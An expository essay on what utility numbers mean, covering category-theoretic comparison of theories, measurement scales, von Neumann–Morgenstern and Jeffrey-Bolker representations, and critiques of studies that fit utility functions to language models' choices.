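Bradley and Weatherall compare whole theories using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are a theory's models, and the arrows are the isomorphisms between them. Every model has at least an identity arrow, which goes from the model to itself and changes nothing.

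A map from one theory to another pairs each model of the old theory with a model of the new one, and each arrow between old models with an arrow between their counterparts. The comparison is useful only if the map preserves empirical content, so that paired models fit the same observations.

The map is full if every arrow between two paired models in the new theory comes from an arrow in the old theory. A map that is not full forgets structure. Removing the paint from the billiard balls is an example. Arrows in the old theory must preserve colour, so none connects the red model to the blue one, but there is an arrow between them once the paint is gone.

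The map is faithful if different arrows between the same two models stay different. A map that is not faithful merges several ways of turning one model into another, and mathematicians say that it forgets "stuff". Replacing the plain arrows with labelled ones merges the different choices of North in this way.

If a map is full and faithful, and every model in the new theory is isomorphic to one the map reaches, then the map forgets nothing and the two theories are equivalent.

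### The test applied to utility

Take a finite list of outcomes and three theories about an agent's attitude to them.

- In the fixed-number theory, the models are utility functions and the only arrows are identities. Utilities of 2 and 1 for the library and the kitchen are one model, 12 and 11 are another, and no arrow connects them.
- The sliding-scale theory has the same utility functions, plus an arrow for every positive affine transformation that turns one into another.
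- In the preference theory, the models are preference orderings over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The orderings satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, and the only arrows are identities.

The map from the fixed-number theory to the sliding-scale theory leaves every utility function as it is. It is not full, because adding ten is an arrow from (2, 1) to (12, 11) in the sliding-scale theory that doesn't come from any arrow in the fixed-number theory. The map therefore forgets structure, namely the zero and the unit. It forgets nothing else, because it is faithful and reaches every model.

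A map from the sliding-scale theory to the preference theory takes each utility function to its ordering of lotteries by expected utility, and every arrow to an identity. This map is full, because two utility functions give the same ordering only if a positive affine transformation relates them. It also reaches every ordering that satisfies the axioms.

Whether the map from utility models to preference models is faithful depends on the agent. If a transformation that turns each utility x into ax + b leaves 1 and 2 unchanged, then a + b = 1 and 2a + b = 2, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the transformation is the identity. Any two different utilities determine a and b in this way, so the map forgets nothing if the agent prefers some outcome to another. For such agents, reduction, which rewrites a utility model in terms of preferences, removes the same structure as sophistication, which declares the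 positive affine transformations to be isomorphisms.

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is an exception. Suppose it gives each of them a utility of 5. Leaving each utility x alone, replacing it with 2x − 5 and replacing it with 3x − 10 all turn 5 into 5. These are three of infinitely many arrows from the utility function to itself, but the preference theory has just one, so here the map is not faithful and forgets stuff. The extra arrows may not mean anything, since they all have the same effect on the model. Bradley and Weatherall raise a similar worry, pointing out that one could add arrows to any theory by stipulating that each model is equivalent to itself in more ways.

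Someone has to decide which observations count before applying the test, because the test doesn't determine which transformations should count as arrows. For the robot whose stored numbers also set its battery use, storing 2 and 1 leads to different predictions from storing 12 and 11, so moving to the sliding-scale theory would lose empirical content.

### Fewer variables without less structure

A standard procedure in physics, symplectic reduction, gives a similar result. For example, a physicist might record a particle's position on a line as the difference between two numbers. The pairs (7, 2) and (8, 3) then both represent position 5. The equations of motion determine how the difference changes but not how each number changes, so one starting pair has many possible futures. Symplectic reduction treats all pairs with the same difference as a single point, leaving only the difference, which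 has a unique future.

Bradley proves in *Excess Structure in the Constrained Hamiltonian Formalism* that this need not remove surplus structure, although it appears to. In the standard formulation of such theories, changing both numbers together is already an isomorphism, so going from there to the reduced theory forgets only stuff. Bradley also compares the standard formulation with a rival in which fewer transformations are isomorphisms. Going from the rival to the standard formulation does forget structure, even though it adds terms to the equations. The number of variables or terms in a theory is therefore a poor guide to how much structure it has.

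Bradley still sees a purpose in symplectic reduction, because it restores unique predictions. Bradley thinks that whether the freedom it removes was redundant depends on what people want to represent.

### Joining descriptions of parts

Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, argue that physicists need gauge redundancy to describe fields. Fields are local, meaning that a description of a large region should follow from descriptions of smaller regions that cover it, together with information about how those descriptions fit together. They argue that gauge transformations carry this information.

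Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole. No single vector potential covers a whole sphere around it, so physicists use two, one covering everything except the south pole and the other everything except the north pole. Where the two overlap, a gauge transformation turns one into the other. The transformation assigns an angle to each point, and this angle makes a whole number of turns as you go around the equator. That number is the monopole's magnetic charge, in suitable units. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a theory without the full set of gauge transformations can't represent all the possible monopoles by joining local descriptions.

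The monopole shows that physicists need an arrow between the two potentials, but it is less clear that they need more than one, because the difference between the potentials already determines the number of turns. The Aharonov-Bohm effect is a better reason to keep the extra arrows. Suppose two arcs cover a ring around the coil and overlap at both ends. There is no magnetic field on the ring, so a physicist can set the potential to zero on each arc. She then has to specify how the phase of the electron's wave (its position in its cycle) on one arc lines up with the phase on the other. If the phases agree at both ends, the stripes on the screen stay where they were. If they agree at one end and differ by 90 degrees at the other, the stripes shift by a quarter of their spacing. A constant change of phase leaves a potential of zero unchanged, so these options correspond to different arrows from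 the same potential to itself. With only the identity arrow, the physicist could join the arcs in only one way and would predict no shift.

Bradley and Weatherall agree that physicists need this freedom, but they deny that it is surplus structure. To remove the extra arrows, a physicist would have to choose a zero of phase at every point of space. That choice adds structure, and around a monopole nobody can make it smoothly everywhere. They compare it to insisting on one coordinate system for all of spacetime, which general relativity doesn't always allow. They think the version with all the gauge transformations succeeds because it has less structure. Since both sides recommend the same mathematics, they disagree mainly about what to call it. But Bradley and Weatherall's terminology has the advantage that it doesn't suggest surplus structure is sometimes indispensable.

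Joining descriptions can also cause trouble for utilities. Suppose one study of an agent assigns utility 2 to the library and 1 to the kitchen, while another assigns 2 to the garden and 1 to the kitchen. The kitchen is the only outcome in both studies, and infinitely many positive affine transformations leave its utility at 1. One changes the garden's utility from 2 to 1.5, which is below the library's, and another changes it to 3, which is above. These transformations are the same kind of extra arrows that seemed to do nothing for the indifferent agent, but here each one amounts to a different hypothesis about what the agent prefers.

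A researcher who standardises each study separately will give both the library and the garden a utility of 1, and may then report that the agent is indifferent between them, although the agent never faced that choice in either study. If the studies had shared a second outcome that the agent liked either more or less than the kitchen, only one transformation would have matched the two scales, and the researcher could have compared the library with the garden.

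## Which parts of a utility function are real?

Decision theorists usually justify utility numbers with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theorem gives conditions under which utilities can represent an agent's preferences, and it specifies which changes to the numbers leave the represented preferences the same.

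### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. It assumes that these preferences, like the preferences between rooms, are complete and transitive, and it adds two conditions on any lotteries L, M and N:

1. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it is indifferent between M and some gamble that yields L or N.
2. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N, whatever N is. The same holds for any other fixed chance of getting N, short of certainty.

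If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v = au + b, where a is positive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which applies economists' models of choice to AI systems, cites von Neumann and Morgenstern for this uniqueness result.

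Suppose an agent prefers a building's library to its kitchen, and its kitchen to its cellar. By continuity, some gamble between the library and the cellar is exactly as good to the agent as the kitchen. If that gamble gives a one in four chance of the library, every utility function that represents the agent's preferences must satisfy u(kitchen) = ¼u(library) + ¾u(cellar). The modeller can set the zero and unit of the scale by giving the cellar and the library any two numbers, as long as the library's is higher. The equation then determines the kitchen's number. If the cellar gets 0 and the library 4, the kitchen gets 1. If they get 10 and 18, it gets 12. The fraction of one quarter is the same on every scale because it describes a gamble that the agent finds as good as the kitchen.

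The theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant objects that real agents have to work out probabilities themselves, so the theorem doesn't explain why anyone should expect to meet an expected utility maximizer. Another replies that a single source of agreed probabilities, such as a fair coin, is enough to calibrate the rest. If an agent is indifferent between a 60 percent chance of a prize and winning the prize if it rains, it gives rain a probability of 60 percent. The reply assumes we can separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities, which is not always possible.

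### Claims that survive a change of scale

In measurement theory, a claim is meaningful if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they permit. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of hardness, permits any change that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, permits positive affine transformations. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, permits only multiplication by a positive constant. A meaningful claim can still be false. For example, "The agent prefers the cellar to the library" is meaningful because it is false on every permitted scale.

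Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities form an interval scale. If the cellar, the kitchen and the library have utilities 0, 1 and 4, then u′ = 2u + 10 represents the same preferences with utilities 10, 12 and 18. The library's utility changes from 4 times the kitchen's to 1.5 times, so "four times as much" is not meaningful. The difference between the library and the kitchen is still three times the difference between the kitchen and the cellar (3 to 1 before, 6 to 2 after).

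If the modeller observes only choices between sure outcomes, and no gambles, the utilities are only ordinal. Mazeika and colleagues, whose utilities for language models appeared earlier, acknowledge that such a utility function is unique only up to monotonic transformations. The modeller may therefore replace utilities of 0, 1 and 4 with 0, 3 and 4, which changes the ratio of the second step to the first from 3 to one third.

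| Claim | From certain outcomes only | From lotteries too |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers the library to the kitchen | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| The step from kitchen to library is three times the step from cellar to kitchen | Not meaningful | Meaningful |
| The cellar has negative utility | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| The agent values the library four times as much as the kitchen | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
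| One agent gets more utility from the library than another does | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Two agents who disagree would have more total utility in the library | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Extra evidence can justify some of these claims. If "no change" is one of the outcomes, the modeller can set its utility to zero. "Negative" then means "worse than no change", which is an ordinary preference. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an attempt by Ren and colleagues to find an absolute zero for language models, so that they could call a model's "experienced utility" positive or negative. Finding such a zero would not by itself show that it separates good feelings from bad ones.

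Money can supply a unit for utility. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* assumes that the utility of buying an item is the item's utility minus its price in dollars. On that assumption, the claim that one hotel room is worth $40 more than another is meaningful. The unit is reliable only to the extent that a dollar matters equally at every price.

Sums of utility across agents are harder to justify. Suppose one agent assigns 4 to the library and 1 to the kitchen, and another assigns 1 and 2. The totals are 5 for the library and 3 for the kitchen. Multiplying the second agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, but the totals become 14 and 21, so the kitchen now ranks higher. Where each agent's zero is set doesn't affect the ranking, because adding a constant to one agent's utilities changes both totals equally, but it would matter if the options differed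 in which agents existed.

### Do the numbers measure strength of desire?

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences all satisfy the axioms and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He took this to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem doesn't show that these utilities are amounts of well-being, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

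The objection also applies to a single agent. The same preferences that 0, 1 and 4 represent with ordinary averaging can be represented by giving the cellar, the kitchen and the library the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and ranking gambles by the average of the squares. For example, the kitchen still ranks equal to a one in four chance of the library with the cellar otherwise, since 1² = ¼ × 2². But the step from the kitchen to the library is now the same size as the step from the cellar to the kitchen, instead of three times as large. If the new numbers measure how strongly the agent desires each room, then the agent desires the two steps equally and is fond of risk. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either description. It guarantees a set of numbers that works with ordinary averaging, and its uniqueness clause applies only to numbers used in that way.

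Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take to get something show how much it matters to them. The independence axiom already excludes a taste for gambling itself. However, it doesn't exclude the second description, because the agent in that description follows the axioms perfectly. The philosopher John Broome suggested that our idea of an amount of good might come from how we weigh goods against each other in uncertain choices. Hilary Greaves argued similarly in 2017 that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning to begin with. If so, it can't be an error to give it one by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

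Greaves's reply is persuasive when nothing else about the agent fixes a quantity, but in a machine something else might. Suppose a robot stores the values 0, 1 and 2 for three rooms and uses them to decide how much battery charge to use to reach each one. When it evaluates a gamble, it squares the values to get 0, 1 and 4 before averaging. Both scales then correspond to something in the robot. An engineer would need the squared values to predict which gambles it will take and the stored values to predict how much charge it will use. Calling one scale the true strength of the robot's desires would add nothing to these two facts.

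### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. A model saw two outcomes, labelled A and B, and had to answer with one letter. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs to fit an average utility and a spread for each outcome.

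Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes they had left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's utilities predicted its more frequent choice in 92.0 percent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (the correlation was 0.76). Preference cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, were rarer in more capable models and fell below 1 percent for the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) replicated the link between capability and coherence using what models do in realistic tasks rather than their stated preferences.

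These results are good evidence that a ranking of outcomes summarises the AI systems' answers well. The gaps between utilities are less certain. They are estimated from how often a system picks each outcome, using a fitted model which assumes that the noise in each utility follows a bell curve and that the system picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Replacing every momentary utility x with eˣ keeps the higher utility higher, so the choice frequencies stay the same. But utilities centred on 0, 1 and 4 are then centred on about 1, 2.7 and 54.6, and the ratio of the steps rises from 3 to about 30. The data alone can't rule out the new scale. The ratio of 3 depends on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve on the original scale, which plays much the same role as averaging without squares in Sen's and Weymark's objection.

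*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes a related criticism of the Bradley–Terry model, a similar formula that AI companies use to train language models on human preferences. If people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with a mistake 95 percent of the time, and prefer safe medical advice over dangerous advice just as often, the formula counts both improvements as equally large. In the paper's experiments, the formula poorly predicted people's direct ratings of how much better one answer was than another.

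Gambles can provide the missing evidence. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes. The average error was smaller for more capable models (the correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87). The comparison tests the scale because fitted utilities that passed it exactly would fail if each utility x were replaced with eˣ. When a model's errors are small, the ratios of gaps between its utilities have some of the meaning they have in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

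Comparisons between different models need more than this because, as Mazeika and colleagues note, each model may have a different assumed starting point. A model whose starting point already includes a cure for cancer may assign little utility to news of a cure.

### Are the exchange rates indifference points?

The rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life is an indifference point, a pair of quantities with equal utility. Such points stay the same under any change of scale that keeps the order, so they are meaningful even without gambles. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated this one from the fitted curves, a·ln(N) + b, rather than by adjusting the numbers until GPT-4o was indifferent.

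A single exchange rate between lives in two countries requires either curves with equal slopes or a fixed number of lives at which to compare them. If both curves have slope a = 1 and the Japanese curve is 2.3 higher, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten American lives to one Japanese life, for any number of lives. If the American slope is instead 0.8, the Japanese slope is still 1, and the Japanese curve starts 1.84 higher, one Japanese life still equals about ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal about 3,150 American lives, or about 32 each.

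Shallow curves also magnify errors. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any item whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, or a typical error of about 0.22. If a curve is that much too high or too low, the rate is off by a factor of 1.6 when the slope is 0.5, and by a factor of 3 when the slope is 0.2. Errors at individual points will partly cancel, but a curve of the wrong shape can be off in the same direction over a range of quantities.

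Some of the exchange rates also require extrapolation. For the well-being of particular people and AI systems, the plotted curves cover quantities from a tenth of a year of healthy life to ten years, a hundredfold range. Any rate above 100 or below one hundredth therefore compares at least one quantity outside that range, and the chart of the resulting rates has a scale from one hundred-thousandth to one thousand. The tenfold rate between American and Japanese lives is less extreme, and the curves Mazeika and colleagues show fit closely. Still, a direct question about one Japanese life and five or twenty American lives would be better evidence for that rate.

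*LLMs Contain Multitudes* uses "exchange rate" in a different sense, to mean one outcome's utility divided by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. The study gave five language models the same choices in five contexts: a neutral prompt, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

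These ratios pass the test for an interval scale, because each one compares two distances from "no change", but they are not indifference points. Suppose saving one Japanese life has a utility of 2, and saving N American lives has a utility of 1 + 0.5·ln(N). The utility ratio for one life each is 2, but it takes about 7.4 American lives to equal one Japanese life. So the factor of 2.47 doesn't show how much the ten-to-one rate would change between contexts. Dividing by the utility of an outcome close to "no change" can also produce very large ratios, which may explain why a few pairs shifted by a factor of more than 100.

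The study's findings about rankings don't depend on the choice of zero, unit or curve. Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings in different contexts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Yet about 61 percent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts, and the rankings of human lives were among the least stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but with the neutral prompt it did so for none.

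### Wording, order and forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these variations, as measured by Pearson correlation, which doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. But utilities can correlate strongly over hundreds of very different outcomes even when the rankings of similar outcomes are unstable. For example, a model could always rank a cure for a disease above a coffee mug and still change its ranking of countries.

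The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt requires a choice. They support this by showing that the utilities fit better when they average the two orders, which turns this pattern into a 50–50 split.

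This interpretation is reasonable, and the car example brackets an indifference point without a fitted curve. However, a simple bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern whenever a preference was too weak to overcome it, and averaging would then make weak preferences look like indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a way to measure the bias separately, by giving two labels to the same alternative. A model without a bias should give each label a probability of one half.

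*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the ranking of lives depends on forcing the model to choose. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using the 11 countries from the exchange rate experiment. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" every time. They conclude that such answers largely result from how researchers ask, and that calling them deep biases risks mistaking an artifact of the evaluation for a property of the model.

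Another possible reading of the result is that a developer may have trained GPT-4o to give the neutral answer to a sensitive question without removing a tendency that affects its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly. Their account of order effects also makes the forced-choice ranking harder to dismiss. If a model without a preference just picks A, averaging over both orders should give every country the same score. A ranking that remains after averaging needs some other explanation, even if it is only a slight tie-breaking tendency.

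Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments measure different things. They averaged ratings of one life against one life, while the exchange rates come from curves over different numbers of lives. A slight tie-breaking tendency could settle a choice between equal numbers of lives, but it shouldn't lead GPT-4o to save one Japanese person instead of nine Americans, as a rate of ten to one predicts. Offering GPT-4o that choice, with "no preference" as a third option, would help separate the two explanations.

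### One ranking or several?

Any utility function assumes a single ranking behind an agent's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

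Chawla and colleagues tested whether models' choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time, this condition requires it to pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time. Any model with a single ranking satisfies the condition if the random variation follows the same distribution for every item. The researchers found more violations than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and the choices remained significantly intransitive when they fixed the prompt and the order of the options.

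They present this as evidence against models like that of Mazeika and colleagues, but that model can violate the condition because it allows each outcome a different spread. Take three outcomes with averages of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Under the formula, the first beats the second almost always, the second beats the third 54 percent of the time, and the first beats the third 58 percent of the time. The violations alone therefore don't refute the model, but a cycle like the one with the athlete does, provided each choice has a reliable majority. This is because, in the formula, the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

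Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several rankings, each internally consistent, much as majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter is consistent. In most cases, a mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. But a single ranking was enough for some models and tasks, including Gemma 4 31B on the question of whom the car should hit. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the rankings they infer, and that correlated random variation could look similar.

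Several models also had cycles when comparing city populations, so cycles aren't specific to values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to mix a ranking that put Denver third among the 50 cities with one that put it 41st. If a mixture is the right description of a model's preferences, a single fitted utility function is an average that may misrepresent every ranking in the mixture, and changing its zero or unit won't fix that.

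### From choices to effort

Mazeika and colleagues claim that utilities shape models' actions as well as their stated preferences. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. This is further evidence that the ranking is not an artifact of the A-or-B format, though the models still had to make a choice.

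*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether language models put more effort into work that serves outcomes with higher fitted utility. The utilities fitted for seven models predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, with the promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise. Work done for a high-utility outcome beat work done for a low-utility one 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

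The models were capable of better work, since adding an appeal to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8 percent. Perhaps they treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but they did not ignore the consequences altogether, because promises to fund harmful causes lowered the quality of their work.

The robot that used battery charge in proportion to its stored numbers had a second scale, effort, to compare with its choices between gambles. These language models have no such scale. Their fitted utilities predict which outcome they will pick, but a larger gap between two utilities can't yet be interpreted as a stronger motive to bring about one of the outcomes.

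## Can an agent's beliefs be separated from its desires?

An agent may be indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and having a 60 percent chance of winning the same prize. We can then conclude that the agent gives rain a probability of 60 percent, but only if the prize is worth as much to the agent in wet weather as in dry.

Suppose the prize is an umbrella, worth 3 to the agent on a wet day and 1 on a dry day. An agent that gives rain a probability of only one third will also be indifferent at 60 percent. The rain gamble is worth ⅓ × 3 = 1, and the 60 percent gamble is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1) = 1. The researcher can't tell from this choice whether the agent expects rain or just has more use for an umbrella when it rains.

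### Utilities that depend on the state

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of how to derive probabilities from preferences. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, such as "library if it rains, kitchen if it's dry". If an agent's preferences between acts meet Savage's conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility for exactly one probability function, as Elliott explains in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. However, the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed what happens without that assumption.

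Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and gives the library a utility of 2 and the kitchen a utility of 1 whatever the weather. We can redescribe the agent as giving rain a probability of 0.8 if we also multiply its utilities for wet days by 0.625 and its utilities for dry days by 2.5.

| Act | Even odds, fixed utilities | Rain at 0.8, utilities that vary |
|---|---|---|
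| Library if wet, kitchen if dry | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Kitchen if wet, library if dry | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Library in any weather | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |

Each multiplier is the state's old probability divided by its new one, so the product of probability and utility stays the same. This works for any new probabilities that are above zero wherever the old ones are. We could even say the agent is 99 percent sure of rain, if we also say it cares roughly 99 times as much about which room it's in on a dry day.

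Savage's other conditions don't exclude the redescription. Roughly, one of them is that replacing a worse consequence with a better one never makes an act worse. That rules out an agent that prefers an umbrella to a sun hat in the rain and the sun hat to the umbrella in dry weather. But multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number never reverses a preference within that state.

New information doesn't separate beliefs from desires either. Suppose the agent sees dark clouds, which are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. On the even-odds description, its odds for rain go from 1:1 to 3:1. On the other description, they go from 4:1 to 12:1, but the agent cares only a quarter as much about what happens when it rains, so the two descriptions still predict the same choices.

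The positive affine transformations allowed by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem multiply every utility by the same number. Here the multiplier can differ from state to state, because adjusting the probabilities compensates for the difference, so many more combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices.

### Mixing probability with utility

In Savage's framework, a modeller can at least stipulate that utilities don't depend on the state. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* has no separate states and consequences, so the stipulation isn't available. Jeffrey gives every proposition both a probability P and a utility V, including propositions about what the agent itself will do. A proposition's utility is an average over the ways it could be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

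V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found that different pairs of P and V can represent the same preferences between propositions. For suitable constants a, b, c and d, the new pair is

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d).

The constants have to meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that the ranking of propositions stays the same. Second, cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X with a positive probability, so that its new probability is also positive. Third, cV(X) + d must equal 1 when X is certain to be true, so that certainty still has probability 1. If c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and the utilities undergo a positive affine transformation.

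For example, let A and its negation each have probability 0.5, with utilities of 1 and −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the probability of A becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its utility becomes 1/1.5 = 2/3. The negation of A now has probability 0.25 and utility −2. The agent still prefers A, and its expected utility is still zero, but it now seems to think A is three times as likely as its negation.

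Abram Demski, in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, draws each proposition as an arrow that extends P horizontally and P × V vertically, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. The slope of the arrow is the proposition's utility, and the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. Moving the tip of every arrow sideways by half the arrow's height preserves these sums and the order of the slopes. In the example above, this turns the arrows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) into (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5).

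Demski illustrates how strange the new beliefs can be. An agent must take a left or right path and thinks two possible worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The agent doesn't know what it will do, so each combination of path and world has probability 0.25. The left path is better on average, and the agent's choice is no evidence about which world it is in. If we rotate all the arrows by 30 degrees, the agent still prefers the left path, but it now believes that if it takes that path, it is about 75 percent likely to be in Right World.

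Someone could exclude the rotated description by assuming that the agent considers its choice independent of the world. Demski notes that axioms like Savage's rule out the rotation, but he considers this cheating. It at least assumes something about the agent's beliefs, which are what we wanted to find out.

The amount of freedom depends on how extreme the agent's utilities are. In the example with A, d is 1, so 1 + cV must be positive for every proposition. If no utility is above 1 or below −1, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and A can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that one unlikely way for A to be true has utility 10, and one unlikely way for it to be false has utility −10. Then c must be between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of A must be between 0.45 and 0.55. If the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities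 are unique.

The transformation leaves some beliefs unchanged. When two propositions have the same utility, it multiplies both of their probabilities by the same factor. So if an agent doesn't care how a coin lands, and gives heads and tails the same probability under one such description, it does so under all of them. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered this way of measuring belief in the 1920s, started from propositions like these, which he called ethically neutral. The difficulty arises for propositions that the agent cares about.

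One reader of Demski's post compares the transformation to the use of risk-neutral probabilities in finance. Suppose an investor thinks a market crash has a 20 percent probability, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a crash. She will pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is a crash. An investor who gives a crash a probability of one third and values dollars equally either way will pay the same amount. The second investor's probability is the risk-neutral one, and analysts use it to price contracts without assuming that anyone believes it.

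Demski suggests that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that we might think of an agent's probabilities as measuring how much it cares about what happens in each world. This goes further than the mathematics, which shows only that preferences between propositions don't determine an agent's probabilities and utilities separately. Something else might still determine them. Another commenter prefers the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on beliefs alone and brings in utility later.

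### Doing without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes keeping Jeffrey's framework but dropping a part of the usual picture of utility that he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical description of a universe, and the agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to each world. The utility of "the library is open" is then the average utility of the worlds where that is true. Demski instead assigns utilities directly to propositions and requires only that they satisfy the averaging formula. An agent could then have preferences about libraries without being able to evaluate an arrangement of every particle in the universe.

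In his example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate the utility of an arbitrary world by reading its history day by day, because if nobody ever presses the button, the program will keep reading forever. But an agent can easily estimate the utility as it goes. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to the button never being pressed, one quarter to a press on the first day, one eighth to the second day, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After a day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to one third and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is one fifth and the expected utility is −6.

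A critical review published with the post agrees that defining utilities over complete physical worlds is a problem, since an agent would have to redefine its goals whenever its theory of physics changed. But the reviewer argues that Jeffrey's framework doesn't solve this unless someone also specifies the language of the propositions and how the agent revises the utilities it assigns to them. According to the reviewer, infra-Bayesian physicalism is an alternative that addresses the problem while keeping a utility function. The reviewer also doubts that we need utilities no program can compute.

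Demski's proposal is similar to what philosophers of physics call reduction, because it removes a function that the agent may never use. But it doesn't separate beliefs from desires, because the only constraint it keeps is the averaging formula, which Jeffrey and Bolker's transformation preserves.

### Mistakes make the problem worse

All of these agents maximize expected utility, but people forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Anyone who wants to infer people's goals therefore also has to work out which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model such agents with a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an agent if together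 they produce its policy.

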